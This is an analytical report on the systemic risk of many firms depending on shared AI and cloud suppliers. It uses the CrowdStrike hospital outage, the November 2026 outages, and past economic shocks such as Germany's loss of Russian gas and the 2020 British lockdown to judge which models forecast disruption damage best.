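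Under the Critical Third Parties regime, the British government can designate a supplier as critical to the financial system, and regulators can then demand information and tests from it. In April 2026, according to Insurance Journal, a parliamentary committee criticised the finance ministry for not committing to bring major AI and cloud companies into the regime before the end of the year. Its chair, Meg Hillier, said the powers were "sitting unused". The Bank of England told the committee in its *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* that a group of firms and officials was studying the concentration of model suppliers.

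### What insurers see

Outside finance, much of the evidence is expert opinion. *The AI Resilience Challenge*, which Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen published on 23 November 2026, draws on 50 interviews from July to September. According to Cueto (2026), *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together*, the report distinguishes two of the routes to systemic failure, which it calls concentration risk (an outage at a shared supplier) and correlation risk (similar mistakes by separate systems).

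The report sorts AI risks into four zones by how well insurers understand them and how widely losses could spread. The table adds an invented hospital example to each zone.

| Zone | Kind of risk | Hospital example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Limited, understandable losses that existing insurance can in principle cover | A booking tool sends 30 patients the wrong date |
| 2 | An identifiable cause that can affect many companies at once | A cloud supplier fails, and 100 hospitals lose the same tool |
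| 3 | Errors that are hard to understand, with unclear liability | A sorting tool ranks a patient too low, and nobody can establish why |
| 4 | Systemic losses whose size and causes are nearly impossible to determine in advance | Several makers' tools underrate the same new disease |

Of the 50 interviewees, 36 were Zurich executives. They know how insurance claims pile up, but their company sells insurance against these losses and would have to pay for them. Business Quarter points out that the study did not measure how often systemic AI failures happen or what they cost. The University of St. Gallen's *AI Resilience* (2026) warns that failures could spread across entire industries.

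Zurich's most useful suggestion for modellers is to watch the insurance market for early signs that a risk is becoming unmanageable, such as rising premiums, lower coverage limits, new exclusions and tougher documentation requirements. In August, insurers such as QBE and Beazley were mostly clarifying how their cyber policies apply to AI rather than adding exclusions, according to a Reuters report that Cueto cites. Either they considered the risk manageable or they had not yet worked out how large it was.

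Correlation risk is the harder of the two to observe. A shared mistake may come to light only through complaints, claims and lawsuits at organisations that don't know about each other, so outage records contain almost no evidence of such mistakes, however common they are.

Cueto also reports research by the Swiss Re Institute and the London School of Economics, which found that the 100 largest US companies described 24% more causal links between their risks than in 2019. AI adoption and dependence on supply chains drove the increase. The figure is based on companies' own reports, so it could have risen because firms have become more dependent on each other or because their lawyers now write longer warnings.

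### The missing count of hospitals

Nobody seems to have published a count of the hospitals, water companies, grid operators or hauliers that depend on any one AI model, or figures for how many hours each could work without its AI tools. Company filings don't provide this information, because a firm that mentions generative AI need not name the model or say what it does.

If 2,232 hospitals shared AI suppliers as much as the financial firms in the Cambridge survey do, a fault at the most widely used supplier would affect about 1,700 of them. If they relied mainly on specialist software with its own models, the same fault might affect a tenth, or about 220. A modeller has little basis for choosing between these assumptions, and the choice changes the result more than most refinements to the model would.

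In a year-long Carnegie study of American infrastructure, Pendleton and colleagues argue that the country is adopting AI faster than it can protect itself against the risks. They compare this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet, and note that utilities have struggled with cyber threats ever since. They also expect AI to replace workers gradually, leaving fewer people able to step in when something fails. The comparison with the 1990s is an analogy, but a model can include the loss of workers. If a utility keeps the same AI tool for five years while losing its experienced operators, an hour's outage does more damage in the fifth year than in the first, even if its suppliers are just as reliable.

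They conclude that governments and firms should add safeguards now, before AI becomes too expensive to remove. One of the three, Bob Kolasky, has also called for stress tests of the infrastructure that AI runs on. He writes in *From Code to Concrete* that the reach of a failure in digital infrastructure "is not well understood".

### The CrowdStrike outage in American hospitals

The best-measured case of a shared fault is the CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024, which did not involve AI. CrowdStrike, a security company, sent out a faulty update to its Falcon software, which protects companies' computers against attacks, and about 8.5 million Windows devices crashed. Staff had to repair each one by hand, because the computers could not start and so could not download the correction.

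*Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect on American hospitals from outside. The team, at the University of California, San Diego, used a system it already had for detecting ransomware attacks. Every three hours, a program tried to contact the hospitals' internet addresses. Another checked the connections hospitals use to exchange patient records. A hospital counted as disrupted if the number of responding addresses moved at least two standard deviations from its average for the previous two weeks, or if its records connection stopped responding.

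By this measure, 759 of 2,232 hospitals (34%) had disruptions right after the update. The signal was clearest in the records connections. An average of 6 failed per day in the two weeks before, with a standard deviation of 3.7, and 128 failed on 19 July, which is 33 standard deviations above the average. A risk model fitted to the earlier days would have given such a day a probability of practically zero.

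The total of 759 is less certain. The address scans flagged 553 hospitals and the records checks flagged 299, but only 93 were on both lists. If both methods covered all 2,232 hospitals, 31% of those with a failed records connection also had missing addresses, only slightly more than the 24% among the rest. The two methods may have detected failures in different systems, so that each missed many affected hospitals, or some hospitals on the longer list may have had ordinary faults.

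Of the 553 hospitals that the address scans flagged, 321 recovered within six hours and 43 took more than 48 hours. (Tully and colleagues also describe these figures as counts of services, but their percentages fit only hospitals.) The median recovery time for the records connections was 5.1 hours. Delays to patients could have lasted much longer than the outages. In the earlier example of an emergency department that loses its sorting tool, staff need another four days to clear the queue after a 48-hour outage.

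Altogether the team found 1,098 services that had failed, and four researchers worked out what each was for.

| Kind of service | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Patient-facing | 239 | Patient records, scan images, monitoring of unborn babies |
| Operational | 169 | Staff rotas, insurance billing, networked printers |
| Research | 58 | Databases for clinical trials |
| Not relevant or unknown | 631 | Donation pages, software still in testing |

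The figure most often quoted is the 239 patient-facing services, but a service could fail without patients being harmed. A hospital may have kept working through an internal route not visible from outside. The American Hospital Association's *CrowdStrike Technology Outage Causing Global Disruption, Including Impacts on Hospitals* (2024), an advisory issued on the day of the outage, describes effects ranging from almost none to delayed procedures, diverted patients and cancellations. Some hospitals were affected only because local emergency call centres were down.

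The study may also have missed failures because it covered only hospitals that use Epic's records system and could not easily detect services that run in the cloud or behind a firewall. AI tools often run this way, so the same method would be worse at detecting an AI supplier's outage.

The outage shows that the simple model of a hundred hospitals was too pessimistic in one respect. In that model, a shared fault disabled every hospital, but the outage reached only about a third of hospitals, and more than half of those recovered within hours. CrowdStrike sent the update shortly after midnight on the American east coast, when most planned treatment had stopped. The same fault at ten on a Monday morning might have done far more damage.

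### Spillovers to neighbouring hospitals

An outage at one hospital can also disrupt its neighbours. In May 2021, criminals disabled the computers of a San Diego hospital group for about a month. Dameff, Tully and colleagues (2023), in *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US*, studied two nearby emergency departments that had not been attacked. Visits there rose 15%, from 6,114 in the four weeks before the attack to 7,039 during it. More ambulances arrived, waits were longer, and more patients left without seeing a doctor.

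This is a rare measurement of a failure cascade, and a regional hospital model needs figures like the size of this increase. But visits in the four weeks after the attack were still 10% above the starting level, so part of the rise may have had another cause, such as patients returning to emergency departments as the pandemic eased. A comparison with similar departments in another city would help to separate the attack's effect from other causes.

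The San Diego attack also helps show the scale of the CrowdStrike outage. If each of the 759 hospitals lost a system for five hours, the total was about 3,800 hospital-hours, roughly the same as six hospitals losing their systems for four weeks. Including the few very long outages would raise the figure. Security software that prevents more than a handful of month-long attacks could therefore save more hospital time than hospitals lose in one such outage, although disruption at hundreds of hospitals on one morning is harder to absorb than the same number of hours spread over a year.

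### The cost of the outage and what the models would have predicted

DHInsights, a digital health publication, puts the cost of the CrowdStrike outage at $5 billion to $10 billion for the 500 largest American companies and close to $2 billion for health care. The health care figure is about a seventh of what Americans spend on health in a day.

The losses were not visible in GDP, which grew at an annual rate of about 3% in the third quarter of 2024, much as in the quarter before. A loss of $5 billion to $10 billion equals 0.07% to 0.14% of a quarter's GDP. If all of it had been lost output, it would have lowered the quarter's annualised growth rate by about 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points. The true effect was almost certainly smaller, because many customers bought the same things a few days later or from another firm. Statisticians often revise the growth rate by as much, so an effect of that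 size can't be detected.

The estimated losses from the CrowdStrike outage were at least 500 times what a quick calculation based on Hulten's theorem would have given beforehand. The theorem values a supplier by its sales, and CrowdStrike's sales were running at a little under $4 billion a year, or about $10 million a day. By this calculation, losing the service for a day would cost the economy about $10 million.

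A production network model would probably have left out CrowdStrike, as it leaves out AI providers, because hospitals spend too little on the product. Had a modeller added the company by hand and removed its service for a day, the model would have shown almost no damage, because a day without security software only raises a hospital's risk of an attack. The harm came from what the software did to the computers it ran on. Models that treat a supplier as a source of inputs cannot represent this kind of failure, which AI agents that can change records or place orders could also cause.

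A common-cause model would have come closest to predicting the outage. Given a list of customers, it would have predicted that many hospitals could lose their computers on the same morning. But the model could not have produced that list, so any estimate of the 34% would have been a guess. A queueing model of one hospital could have estimated the delays from an outage of a given length, but not how many hospitals would be down at once.

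### The outages of November 2026

Between 11 and 17 November 2026, failures hit Microsoft's office software, several American banks, Apple's services and the National Security Agency's internal network. On 13 November, the Federal Aviation Administration stopped flights across the country. The Associated Press (November 2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, called it the longest nationwide grounding in 25 years.

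In *The Real Reason Why Everything Seems to Be Crashing*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, Segal (2026) concludes from the public evidence that the failures were unconnected and had different technical causes. None of the organisations blamed hackers. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, said there had been no cyberattack and no coordinated effort by another state.

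People suspected AI partly because the FAA had installed an AI-supported tool for managing air traffic a few days before the grounding. The transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, denied that the tool was connected to the core radar and tracking systems, and the FAA blamed a new router. According to the government's fuller explanation, reported by VandeHei and Allen (2026) in the Axios column *Trust, but prepare*, technicians were replacing old copper wires with fibre when a network problem overwhelmed the older equipment and spread until flights had to stop.

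Such coincidences will become common as organisations adopt more AI. If an agency changes one of its AI tools every two weeks, about one in five of its outages will fall within three days after such a change, even if AI causes none of them.

The evidence for an indirect role is better. Security researchers have used AI to find serious flaws in widely used software, including the programming languages PHP and Java, and organisations are rushing to install patches before attackers exploit the flaws. A rushed patch can itself break a system. According to the Associated Press, Clayton attributed the NSA's outage to such patching, while Microsoft said that AI did not cause its failure. VandeHei and Allen give a second-hand account, citing a report that bank executives and NSA officials told lawmakers that rushed patches had contributed to some of the outages. The column's broader claim, that the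 glitches were the first wave of unintended consequences of powerful AI, fits the patching cases much better than the grounding, which was by far the most disruptive of the week's failures and began with a cable replacement.

Whether five large failures in a week need a common explanation depends on how often such failures normally happen. If they occur independently about once a week, a week with five or more happens roughly every five years. If they occur once a month, such a week happens less than once every 4,000 years. There is no agreed list of large outages for calculating the usual rate, and after the first two or three, journalists report failures they would otherwise have ignored.

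Hurried patching could make outages cluster even if the organisations share no supplier, make different mistakes and don't pass failures to one another. Suppose each of 100 organisations installs ten urgent patches a month, and each patch has a 0.1% chance of causing a serious outage. This causes one serious outage a month on average. If AI-found flaws raise the number of patches to 50 per organisation, and haste doubles the risk of each patch, the average rises to ten a month.

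Few models of either kind allow for this. In a growth model, AI that finds software flaws counts as a productivity gain. In a reliability model with fixed failure rates, the number of outages stays the same however fast patches arrive. A queueing model could represent the problem by treating software flaws as the arrivals and the technicians who fix them as the staff. When AI finds flaws faster than technicians can test the patches, either the backlog grows or technicians spend less time testing each patch.

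The grounding of flights illustrates a different gap. The FAA is the only provider of air traffic control for American airlines, so its network is a single point of failure for the industry. A map built from payments between firms would leave it out, because the FAA is a government agency and airlines do not buy its service as they buy fuel. Engineers who knew the network could have identified the danger without an economic model.

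### Outages that reach AI companies

AI companies publish status pages that list when their services failed and for how long, but not which hospitals or banks had to stop work as a result. An outage that halted a hospital's sorting tool would look the same on these pages as one that interrupted students writing essays.

On 18 November 2025, a failure at Cloudflare, which directs and protects traffic for a large share of the world's websites, made ChatGPT and many other services unreachable for several hours. Cloudflare uses a machine-learning model to recognise automated visitors. By its own account, a file that supplies the model's inputs had unexpectedly doubled in size, and the software that read the file crashed. An AI system was thus part of the cause and ChatGPT was among the services affected, although neither had made a bad judgement. A hospital with two AI suppliers gains little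 protection from the second if both rely on the same company to direct their traffic.

### The limits of case reports

Reported outages are a selected sample. A faulty update that a supplier catches after sending it to 1% of its customers rarely makes the news, but a modeller would want to count it because it shows both that the fault occurred and that a precaution worked. Slow declines in quality are missing from the sample for the same reason as shared mistakes.

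Large failures are also too rare to give a reliable estimate of their frequency. If companies had used a type of software for ten years and seen one failure on the scale of CrowdStrike's, the usual 95% interval for the true rate would run from about once in 400 years to about once in two years. A supervisor deciding how much to spend on prevention would reach opposite conclusions at the two ends of that range.

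Most case reports also don't estimate what would have happened at the disrupted organisations without the disruption. In the CrowdStrike case, researchers could do this by using the 1,473 of 2,232 hospitals with no detected disruption as a comparison group. With patient records from both groups, they could compare waiting times, cancelled operations and deaths before and after 19 July, allowing for ways the groups may differ, such as size or location. Such a study would show how much less a hospital can do without its computers, which researchers currently have to assume in the hospital models.

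## Forecasts checked against past shocks

No failure of a shared AI service has yet been large enough to show which kind of model forecasts better, but other shocks offer a partial test. Economists published numerical forecasts before Russia cut off Germany's gas in 2022 and during the British lockdown of 2020, which can now be compared with the outcomes. The forecasters disagreed mostly about how quickly firms can replace something they suddenly lack, and estimates of the damage from an AI outage depend on the same question.

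### The German gas forecasts

Germany bought about 55% of its gas from Russia when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Less than two weeks later, Rüdiger Bachmann and other economists estimated how a sudden stop in these imports would affect the German economy. Their multi-sector model, built on Baqaee and Farhi's theory, covered 30 industries in each of 40 countries. The model let firms replace a little of their gas with other inputs and import goods that take a lot of gas to make. The economists forecast that output in the first year would be 1% to 3% lower than with Russian gas.

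Industry and its allies expected much worse, with studies paid for by trade unions and business associations estimating the loss at 6% to 12%. The head of the chemicals company BASF asked whether Germans wanted to "destroy our entire economy", and Chancellor Olaf Scholz called it irresponsible to rely on mathematical models for such a question. The pessimists traced the effects of a gas shortage from plant to plant. Glassworks need gas, drug makers need bottles and hospitals need drugs, so they expected each failure to cause the next. If no plant can replace any input, 20% less gas means 20% less of everything that depends on it.

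Moll, Schularick and Zachmann (2023), in *The Power of Substitution*, explain why a little flexibility changes this result so much. Moll and Schularick had worked on the original forecast, so they were judging their own work. The paper treats Germany as a single producer that spends 1% of its costs on gas. A 20% fall in gas supply lowers output by 20% if the elasticity of substitution is zero, but by only 2.7% if it is 0.05. The table applies the same formula to larger shortages.

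| Fall in gas supply | Elasticity 0 | Elasticity 0.05 | Elasticity 0.1 | Elasticity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, the actual fall in consumption | −20% | −2.7% | −0.7% | −0.2% |
| 30%, a fall assumed in the 2022 forecast | −30% | −11% | −2.3% | −0.4% |
| 41%, all Russian gas with no replacement | −41% | −25% | −8% | −0.5% |

The 2.3% in the middle row equals the largest estimate by Bachmann and colleagues, who rounded it up to 3% to allow for effects their model left out. The neighbouring figure, 11%, is close to the other side's most pessimistic forecast. Nobody could have measured in March 2022 whether the elasticity was 0.05 or 0.1, so the optimists' case was less secure than a comparison of 20% with 2.7% suggests, and it depended on keeping the shortage small.

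Bachmann and colleagues also checked their forecast using the correction to Hulten's theorem described earlier, in which the loss depends on how much the scarce input's share of spending rises. If gas imports fall by 30% and gas's share of national spending rises from 1.2% to 4.8%, their formula gives a loss of about 1%. By the same formula, a 12% loss would require gas to take up around 70% of Germany's national spending. The share actually rose from about 1% to about 4% at its peak.

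### How Germany managed without Russian gas

Russia reduced deliveries through its main pipeline to Germany in June 2022 and stopped them at the end of August. From July to the following March, the missing Russian gas equalled 41% of Germany's earlier consumption. Extra deliveries from other countries, especially Norway, replaced most of it. Gas consumption fell by about 20%, with industry using 26% less and households 17% less. Germany's GDP rose by almost 2% in 2022 as a whole, but fell by 0.4% in the last quarter and then stagnated.

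Moll and colleagues found no sign of a large failure cascade. Production in energy-intensive industries, such as chemicals, paper and metals, fell by nearly 20%, while other industrial production fell only slightly. The energy-intensive industries make up about 16% of German industrial production, and manufacturing is about a quarter of the economy, so their losses alone would have lowered GDP by a little under 1%.

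The economists also got some details wrong. In August 2022, Bachmann and colleagues worked out how Germany could save enough gas for the winter. They expected industry to save 26% and households 16%, which was almost exactly right. But they expected power stations to save 45%, and the actual figure was 2%, because French nuclear reactors were under repair and a drought had reduced hydroelectric power.

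A whole economy can substitute away from gas more easily than a single plant, even if no plant can replace any of its gas. Suppose a country has 100 factories with fixed recipes, and ten of them burn half the gas but make 5% of the output. If the gas supply falls by a fifth, the country can close four of the ten and keep the other 96 running. It loses 2% of its output rather than 20%, as long as the closed factories' customers can buy the same goods elsewhere.

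BASF did something similar. It cut production of ammonia, which takes a lot of gas to make, at its main German site, made more at its plants abroad and bought some on the world market. Moll and colleagues cite a study which found that 300 products accounted for about 90% of German industry's gas use, and that most were widely traded. An engineer who said that the ammonia plant could not run without gas would have been right, but Germany could still get ammonia from abroad.

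Substitution also gets easier with time. A glassmaker can't switch a furnace from gas to oil overnight, but at least one in Germany did so over a longer period. Because households use little gas in summer, even firms that lost their supply in April would have had months to prepare for winter.

### Objections to the German result

Krebs (2023), who had written one of the pessimistic studies of 2022 for the German trade union federation, argues in *The Energy Crisis in Germany* that the crisis was far more costly than the GDP figures suggest. He notes that the German economy was recovering from the pandemic and that official forecasters had expected rapid growth. A year after the invasion, output was 4.3% below the forecast made by five research institutes. By the same method, the gap was 2.5% in the 2020 pandemic and 5.8% in the financial crisis.

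Krebs is right that growth in 2022 is hard to interpret without an estimate of what it would otherwise have been. But his 4.3% seems to be the gap at the end of the year, when it was largest. He puts the total cost at €100 billion, about 2.6% of Germany's annual GDP, which is within the range that Bachmann and colleagues had forecast. That total also includes the war's other effects on the economy and any forecasting errors the institutes would have made in a normal year.

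His point about wages is harder to answer. Germany's real wages fell by 4% in 2022, the largest drop since records began in 1950. Its bill for imported energy rose from €70 billion to €137 billion. GDP does not record this loss of about 2% of national income, because it measures what a country produces and not what it can afford. A model can therefore forecast output well and still miss much of the harm to households.

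Krebs also credits luck and government action. The government bought gas on world markets at almost any price, and gave households and firms payments based on their past gas use, so they still saved money by using less. Asian demand for gas was weak, and Krebs considers the winter mild. Moll and colleagues reply that the winter was no warmer than the previous four, and that the weather explains only about an eighth of the gas saved in 2022. The research institutes put the weather's share at about a third because they compared 2022 with 2021, which was unusually cold. Germany also had bad luck, including the French reactor outages and a fire at a large American gas export terminal.

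The institutes also found that industry made two-thirds of its gas savings by producing less and one-third by switching fuels or wasting less. Krebs takes this as evidence against substitution. It does show that plants could replace little of their gas in the first year, as their managers had said. But the losses stayed mostly within those plants, so the finding doesn't support the prediction that the rest of industry would fail with them.

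Krebs's worst case, a loss of 5% to 12%, assumed a severe gas shortage that never happened. The institutes' estimate of a 10% loss assumed that manufacturers would have to cut their gas use by roughly two-thirds within a quarter. The outcome therefore can't directly refute these forecasts. Moll and colleagues calculate that even if Russian gas had stopped on 1 April 2022, Germany's gas stores would still have been about a quarter full at the end of the winter. Krebs expects that prices in that case would have risen much further and stayed high for months.

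Bachmann and colleagues modelled many industries and countries, while the pessimists relied partly on reports from individual plants, so the German dispute did not cleanly pit aggregate models against bottom-up ones. The more successful forecast allowed for substitution between parts of the economy.

### Essential inputs in the British lockdown

In *Forecasting the propagation of pandemic shocks with a dynamic input-output model* (2022), Pichler, Pangallo and colleagues review a forecast they released in May 2020, after Britain's sudden lockdown that March. Their production-network model treats each of 55 industries as one firm, keeps prices fixed and runs in daily steps. Each day, every industry orders inputs to meet recent demand and refill its stocks, then produces as much as its workers and supplies allow. If it can't fill every order, it divides its output among customers in proportion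 to their orders.

The model's main innovation is its treatment of missing inputs. *In and out of lockdown* (Pichler, Pangallo and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the study, illustrates the problem with steel. Steelmakers buy restaurant meals, presumably for canteens and clients. In a model that requires inputs in fixed proportions, closing restaurants stops steel production. In the usual flexible models, steelmakers can replace iron with restaurant meals. To avoid both unrealistic results, Pichler and colleagues asked industry analysts whether each industry could keep producing for two months without each of its inputs. The analysts rated about 15% of all possible links between industries as critical and another 10% as important.

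The forecast was for British GDP in the second quarter of 2020 to be 21.5% lower than at the end of 2019, and the first official estimate was 22.1% lower. (A table in the 2022 paper swaps the two figures, which doesn't change the size of the error.) The Bank of England had forecast a fall of about 30%. The median of other forecasts, adjusted to the same starting point, was a fall of about 18%.

The modellers took the shock as given and forecast how it would spread. By late May the quarter was more than half over and the lockdown rules were public. The direct effects that they put in lowered total sales by 17%, and the resulting shortages and lost orders brought the fall to almost 27%, close to the official figures. A model without these indirect effects would have underestimated the fall by several percentage points. In a version of the model with completely fixed production recipes, sales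 fell by up to 60%.

Pichler and colleagues acknowledge that different combinations of assumptions can give the same total. A severe shock in a flexible economy can reduce GDP about as much as a milder shock in a rigid one, so one accurate GDP figure is weak evidence that the mechanism is right. Industry-level results are a harder test, and the typical error there was about 12 to 14 percentage points. The model predicted car production at 63% of normal, but actual production was only a little above 20%, because most carmakers closed voluntarily and could not get imported parts, factors the model left out. It also missed the near-total stop in air travel.

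The model did better where the effect came from other industries. Public administration and a group of scientific and technical services both suffered very small direct shocks. Public administration continued almost as normal because its main customer was the government, whereas the technical services lost about a quarter of their output when business customers cancelled orders. The model predicted this difference, and also predicted that cement makers would recover when construction did.

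When Pichler and colleagues halved every industry's inventories in their model, the indirect losses grew over the following weeks until they were about as large as the direct ones. In some simulations, reopening a few industries lowered total output, because they competed for scarce inputs with industries that were already short of them.

In one simulation with the same model, national output fell by half when the machinery repair and installation industry, which is less than 0.5% of the economy, lost 80% of its capacity for a month. Hulten's theorem would give a loss of under 0.4%. Neither number is credible, because firms can postpone some repairs but not all. An AI provider would also be a small industry that many others need, so its simulated importance would depend on analysts' judgement of how well other firms could manage without it.

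### The 2011 earthquake

*Supply Chain Disruptions* (Carvalho, Nirei and colleagues, 2021) found that the earthquake and tsunami that struck north-eastern Japan in March 2011 harmed the suppliers and customers of the firms it hit, and then the firms that traded with those suppliers and customers. An earlier version of the study found that when firms in the disaster area went out of business, sales growth slowed even at customers three links away in the supply chain.

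Carvalho and colleagues then used a production-network model to estimate that the disaster lowered Japan's GDP growth by 0.47 percentage points. In Jesus College's *Research shows how supply chain disruptions increased the economic impact*, Carvalho explains that the stricken area was too small a part of the economy to account for the national slowdown. An economist who looked only at that area's output would have underestimated the loss, and one who assumed that every customer needed every supplier would have predicted a collapse.

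The earthquake is weaker evidence about forecasting than the gas cut-off or the lockdown, because Carvalho and colleagues made their estimate after the event. It still helps in comparing time horizons, since the research described earlier found almost no substitution soon after the disaster and weak substitution over the following year. The earlier version of *Supply Chain Disruptions* also found that firms with trading partners in the disaster area tended to find new partners.

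### Agent-based models as forecasters

Central banks usually forecast with dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models, which describe an economy through a few typical households and firms that plan ahead. For many years, economists objected that agent-based models have so many adjustable parts that modellers can fit them to any past data. An out-of-sample forecast is a fairer test because it covers a period whose data the modeller did not use to fit the model.

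Poledna, Miess and colleagues (2023), in *Economic forecasting with an agent-based model*, built a model of Austria with 64 industries and millions of individual people and firms. Buyers search for sellers and may not find what they want, so shortages can occur. The researchers made forecasts by matching the model to the economy in a particular quarter, running it forward many times with random disturbances, and averaging the results. They compared its forecast errors for GDP, inflation, consumption and investment with those of a DSGE model and several statistical models, and found it competitive with both types.

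*Data-Driven Economic Agent-Based Models* (2024), a review of the field, describes the Austrian model as the most influential of its type. The oldest one known to the reviewers, from 1974, reproduced American statistics for 1967 to 1970. Later models have improved on the Austrian one. In *Forecasting Macroeconomic Dynamics using a Calibrated Data-Driven Agent-based Model*, Wiese, Kaszowska-Mojsa and colleagues (2024) added housing and more varied households, then tested the expanded model on 38 countries. It clearly outperformed both the Austrian model and a simple rule that predicts each variable from its last value.

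Matching a DSGE model or a simple statistical benchmark is a less demanding test than it sounds. *Macroeconomic Forecasting from Input-Output Tables Alone* (2026) cites research showing that DSGE models are no more accurate than simple statistical benchmarks when forecasting more than one quarter ahead. Critics had doubted that a detailed model could forecast as well as simpler ones. An agent-based model that does so answers that doubt, but the result doesn't show that detail makes forecasts much better.

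Root mean squared error, the usual measure, also gives great weight to crises. Suppose one model misses growth by half a point in 39 quarters and by ten points in a crisis quarter, while another misses by one point in the 39 and by five in the crisis. The second has the smaller overall error, 1.3 points against 1.7, although it did worse in 39 of the 40 quarters. This weighting may be appropriate for studying systemic risk, but a ranking that depends on one quarter is not very reliable.

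In *Forecasting economic crises*, Hommes and Poledna (2026) report that their model of the euro area outperforms benchmarks out of sample and predicts the start of the 2008 recession without any outside shock. They attribute this to feedback between firms, households and banks, which DSGE models lose when economists simplify the models enough to solve them. The result is promising, but Hommes and Poledna built their model after the crises, and knowing that a recession is coming may affect which features people choose. A forecast published before the next recession would be better evidence.

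### Is it a matter of time?

The time firms have to adapt would explain most of these results. Over months, firms find other inputs and suppliers, so detailed models with fixed links predict too much damage. Within hours or days, firms can replace very little, so aggregate models that assume smooth substitution predict too little damage. The table compares this explanation with the cases.

| Case | Time to adapt | What came closest | Does it fit? |
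|---|---|---|---|
| Russian gas, 2022 | Months | Model with substitution between industries and countries | Yes |
| British lockdown, 2020 | Days at first, then weeks | Network model with essential inputs and stocks | Partly |
| Japanese earthquake, 2011 | None at first, then a year | Network model with some substitution, fitted afterwards | Mostly |
| CrowdStrike outage, 2024 | Hours | Common-cause model, if it had a customer list | Yes |
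| Ordinary forecasts of GDP | Quarters to years | Agent-based models, roughly level or ahead | No |

The agent-based forecasts are the clearest exception. They come from the most detailed models, and over a year or more they do at least as well as forecasts from simpler ones. Fixed links between firms and suppliers make a model too pessimistic, not detail alone. A bottom-up model can avoid this by letting firms look for new suppliers, but it still needs estimates of how quickly they find them.

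The lockdown is also an imperfect example of aggregate forecasts underestimating sudden shocks, because the Bank of England's forecast of a 30% fall was too high. At least part of its error came from guessing the size of the shock, which no theory of substitution can supply. British institutions' forecasts that month ranged from 16% to 30%, a spread larger than the indirect effects Pichler and colleagues estimated.

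The size of a shortage can matter as much as its length, and the cases don't separate the two. Germany was short of about 20% of its gas for nine months, after replacing the rest of the lost supply, while an outage removes a whole service for a few hours. With an elasticity of 0.05, the formula for gas gives an output loss of 2.7% for a 20% shortage and 36% for a 50% shortage. None of the cases involved the complete loss of an essential input for months, so they give no evidence that substitution would prevent large losses in that situation.

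Stocks complicate the comparison further. A shortage hurts production only after stocks run out, and only until a replacement arrives. If a factory has 30 days of parts and needs 40 days to find a new supplier, it stops for ten days. Germany's gas stores could hold about a quarter of a year's consumption, which gave firms time to adjust. *Production networks and epidemic spreading* (2020), where the lockdown forecast first appeared, points out that most economy-wide models compare the situation before a shock with the situation after everyone has adjusted, and treat the time in between as zero.

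### Where a failure of shared AI would fall

An outage of a shared AI service would be a short-run shock. A haulier can calculate tomorrow's routes today, but a hospital can't sort patients who haven't arrived. Most uses can't be done in advance, so losses begin within minutes. An aggregate model would therefore underestimate the damage on the day, as Hulten's theorem did for the CrowdStrike outage.

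A long interruption would be more like the gas cut-off. A supplier might go bankrupt, or a government might order it to withdraw a model for several months. Its customers could then switch to other models, which might take a programmer only an afternoon for simple uses. A hospital would need longer because it has to test a new sorting tool before using it with patients.

Customers can switch only if the remaining suppliers have spare computing capacity, which would replace lost AI services as Norwegian gas replaced some of the gas Germany lost. Suppose three suppliers each serve a third of the market, and one stops. If all three had been using 80% of their capacity, the other two can meet 83% of total demand. If they had been using 95%, the other two can meet only 70%. If AI services had the same 1% share of costs as gas and an elasticity of 0.05, output would fall by 1.4% in the first case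 and 11% in the second.

A fault shared by every supplier would remove this protection. Germany's firms coped partly because foreign factories still had gas and could sell them ammonia, aluminium and plastics. If those factories had depended on the same pipeline, the country could have replaced little more than its individual plants could. The same applies to hospitals that expect their neighbours to take patients when both use tools built on one AI model. The claim that economies adapt more easily than plants depends on some plants escaping the shock, which is less likely when many plants adopt the same AI model.

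When an AI service keeps running but gives wrong answers, adaptation can't begin until somebody notices. A bank that finds out after eight weeks that its credit model has misjudged borrowers has had no time to adapt. This problem didn't arise in the German and British forecasts, because everyone knew that the gas had stopped and the shops had closed.

### When people can no longer do the work

Staff who can do the work by hand are the closest equivalent to a stock of AI services. In the simulated lockdown, smaller stocks made the indirect damage much worse. A loss of manual skill would probably have a similar effect, though no forecast has yet tested this. In the earlier example of an emergency department, the queue took 12 hours to clear after a six-hour outage. If staff who are out of practice can sort only five patients an hour by hand instead of seven, 24 patients are waiting when the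 tool returns, and the queue takes 24 hours to clear.

In the earlier example, the provider's customers produce 20% of GDP. If they could work at only 70% of their normal pace without the service, instead of 90%, a one-day outage would cost the country $4.9 billion instead of $1.6 billion.

Lost skills would also lengthen the short run. A firm that can no longer get a part may find another supplier in weeks, but a hospital that has let its experienced triage nurses go may need years to train new ones. In the German case, adaptation became easier with each month after the shock. With AI, adaptation may also become harder the longer hospitals rely on it before a shock, so a modeller who measures how well they coped with an outage in 2026 could underestimate the damage from the same outage in 2031.

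The German experience is a reasonable guide to an AI failure that lasts for months if firms keep their manual capacity. Without that capacity, models with fixed links could remain accurate for much longer than the few days in which they are usually at their best, and the outcome would depend on how quickly a replacement AI service became available.
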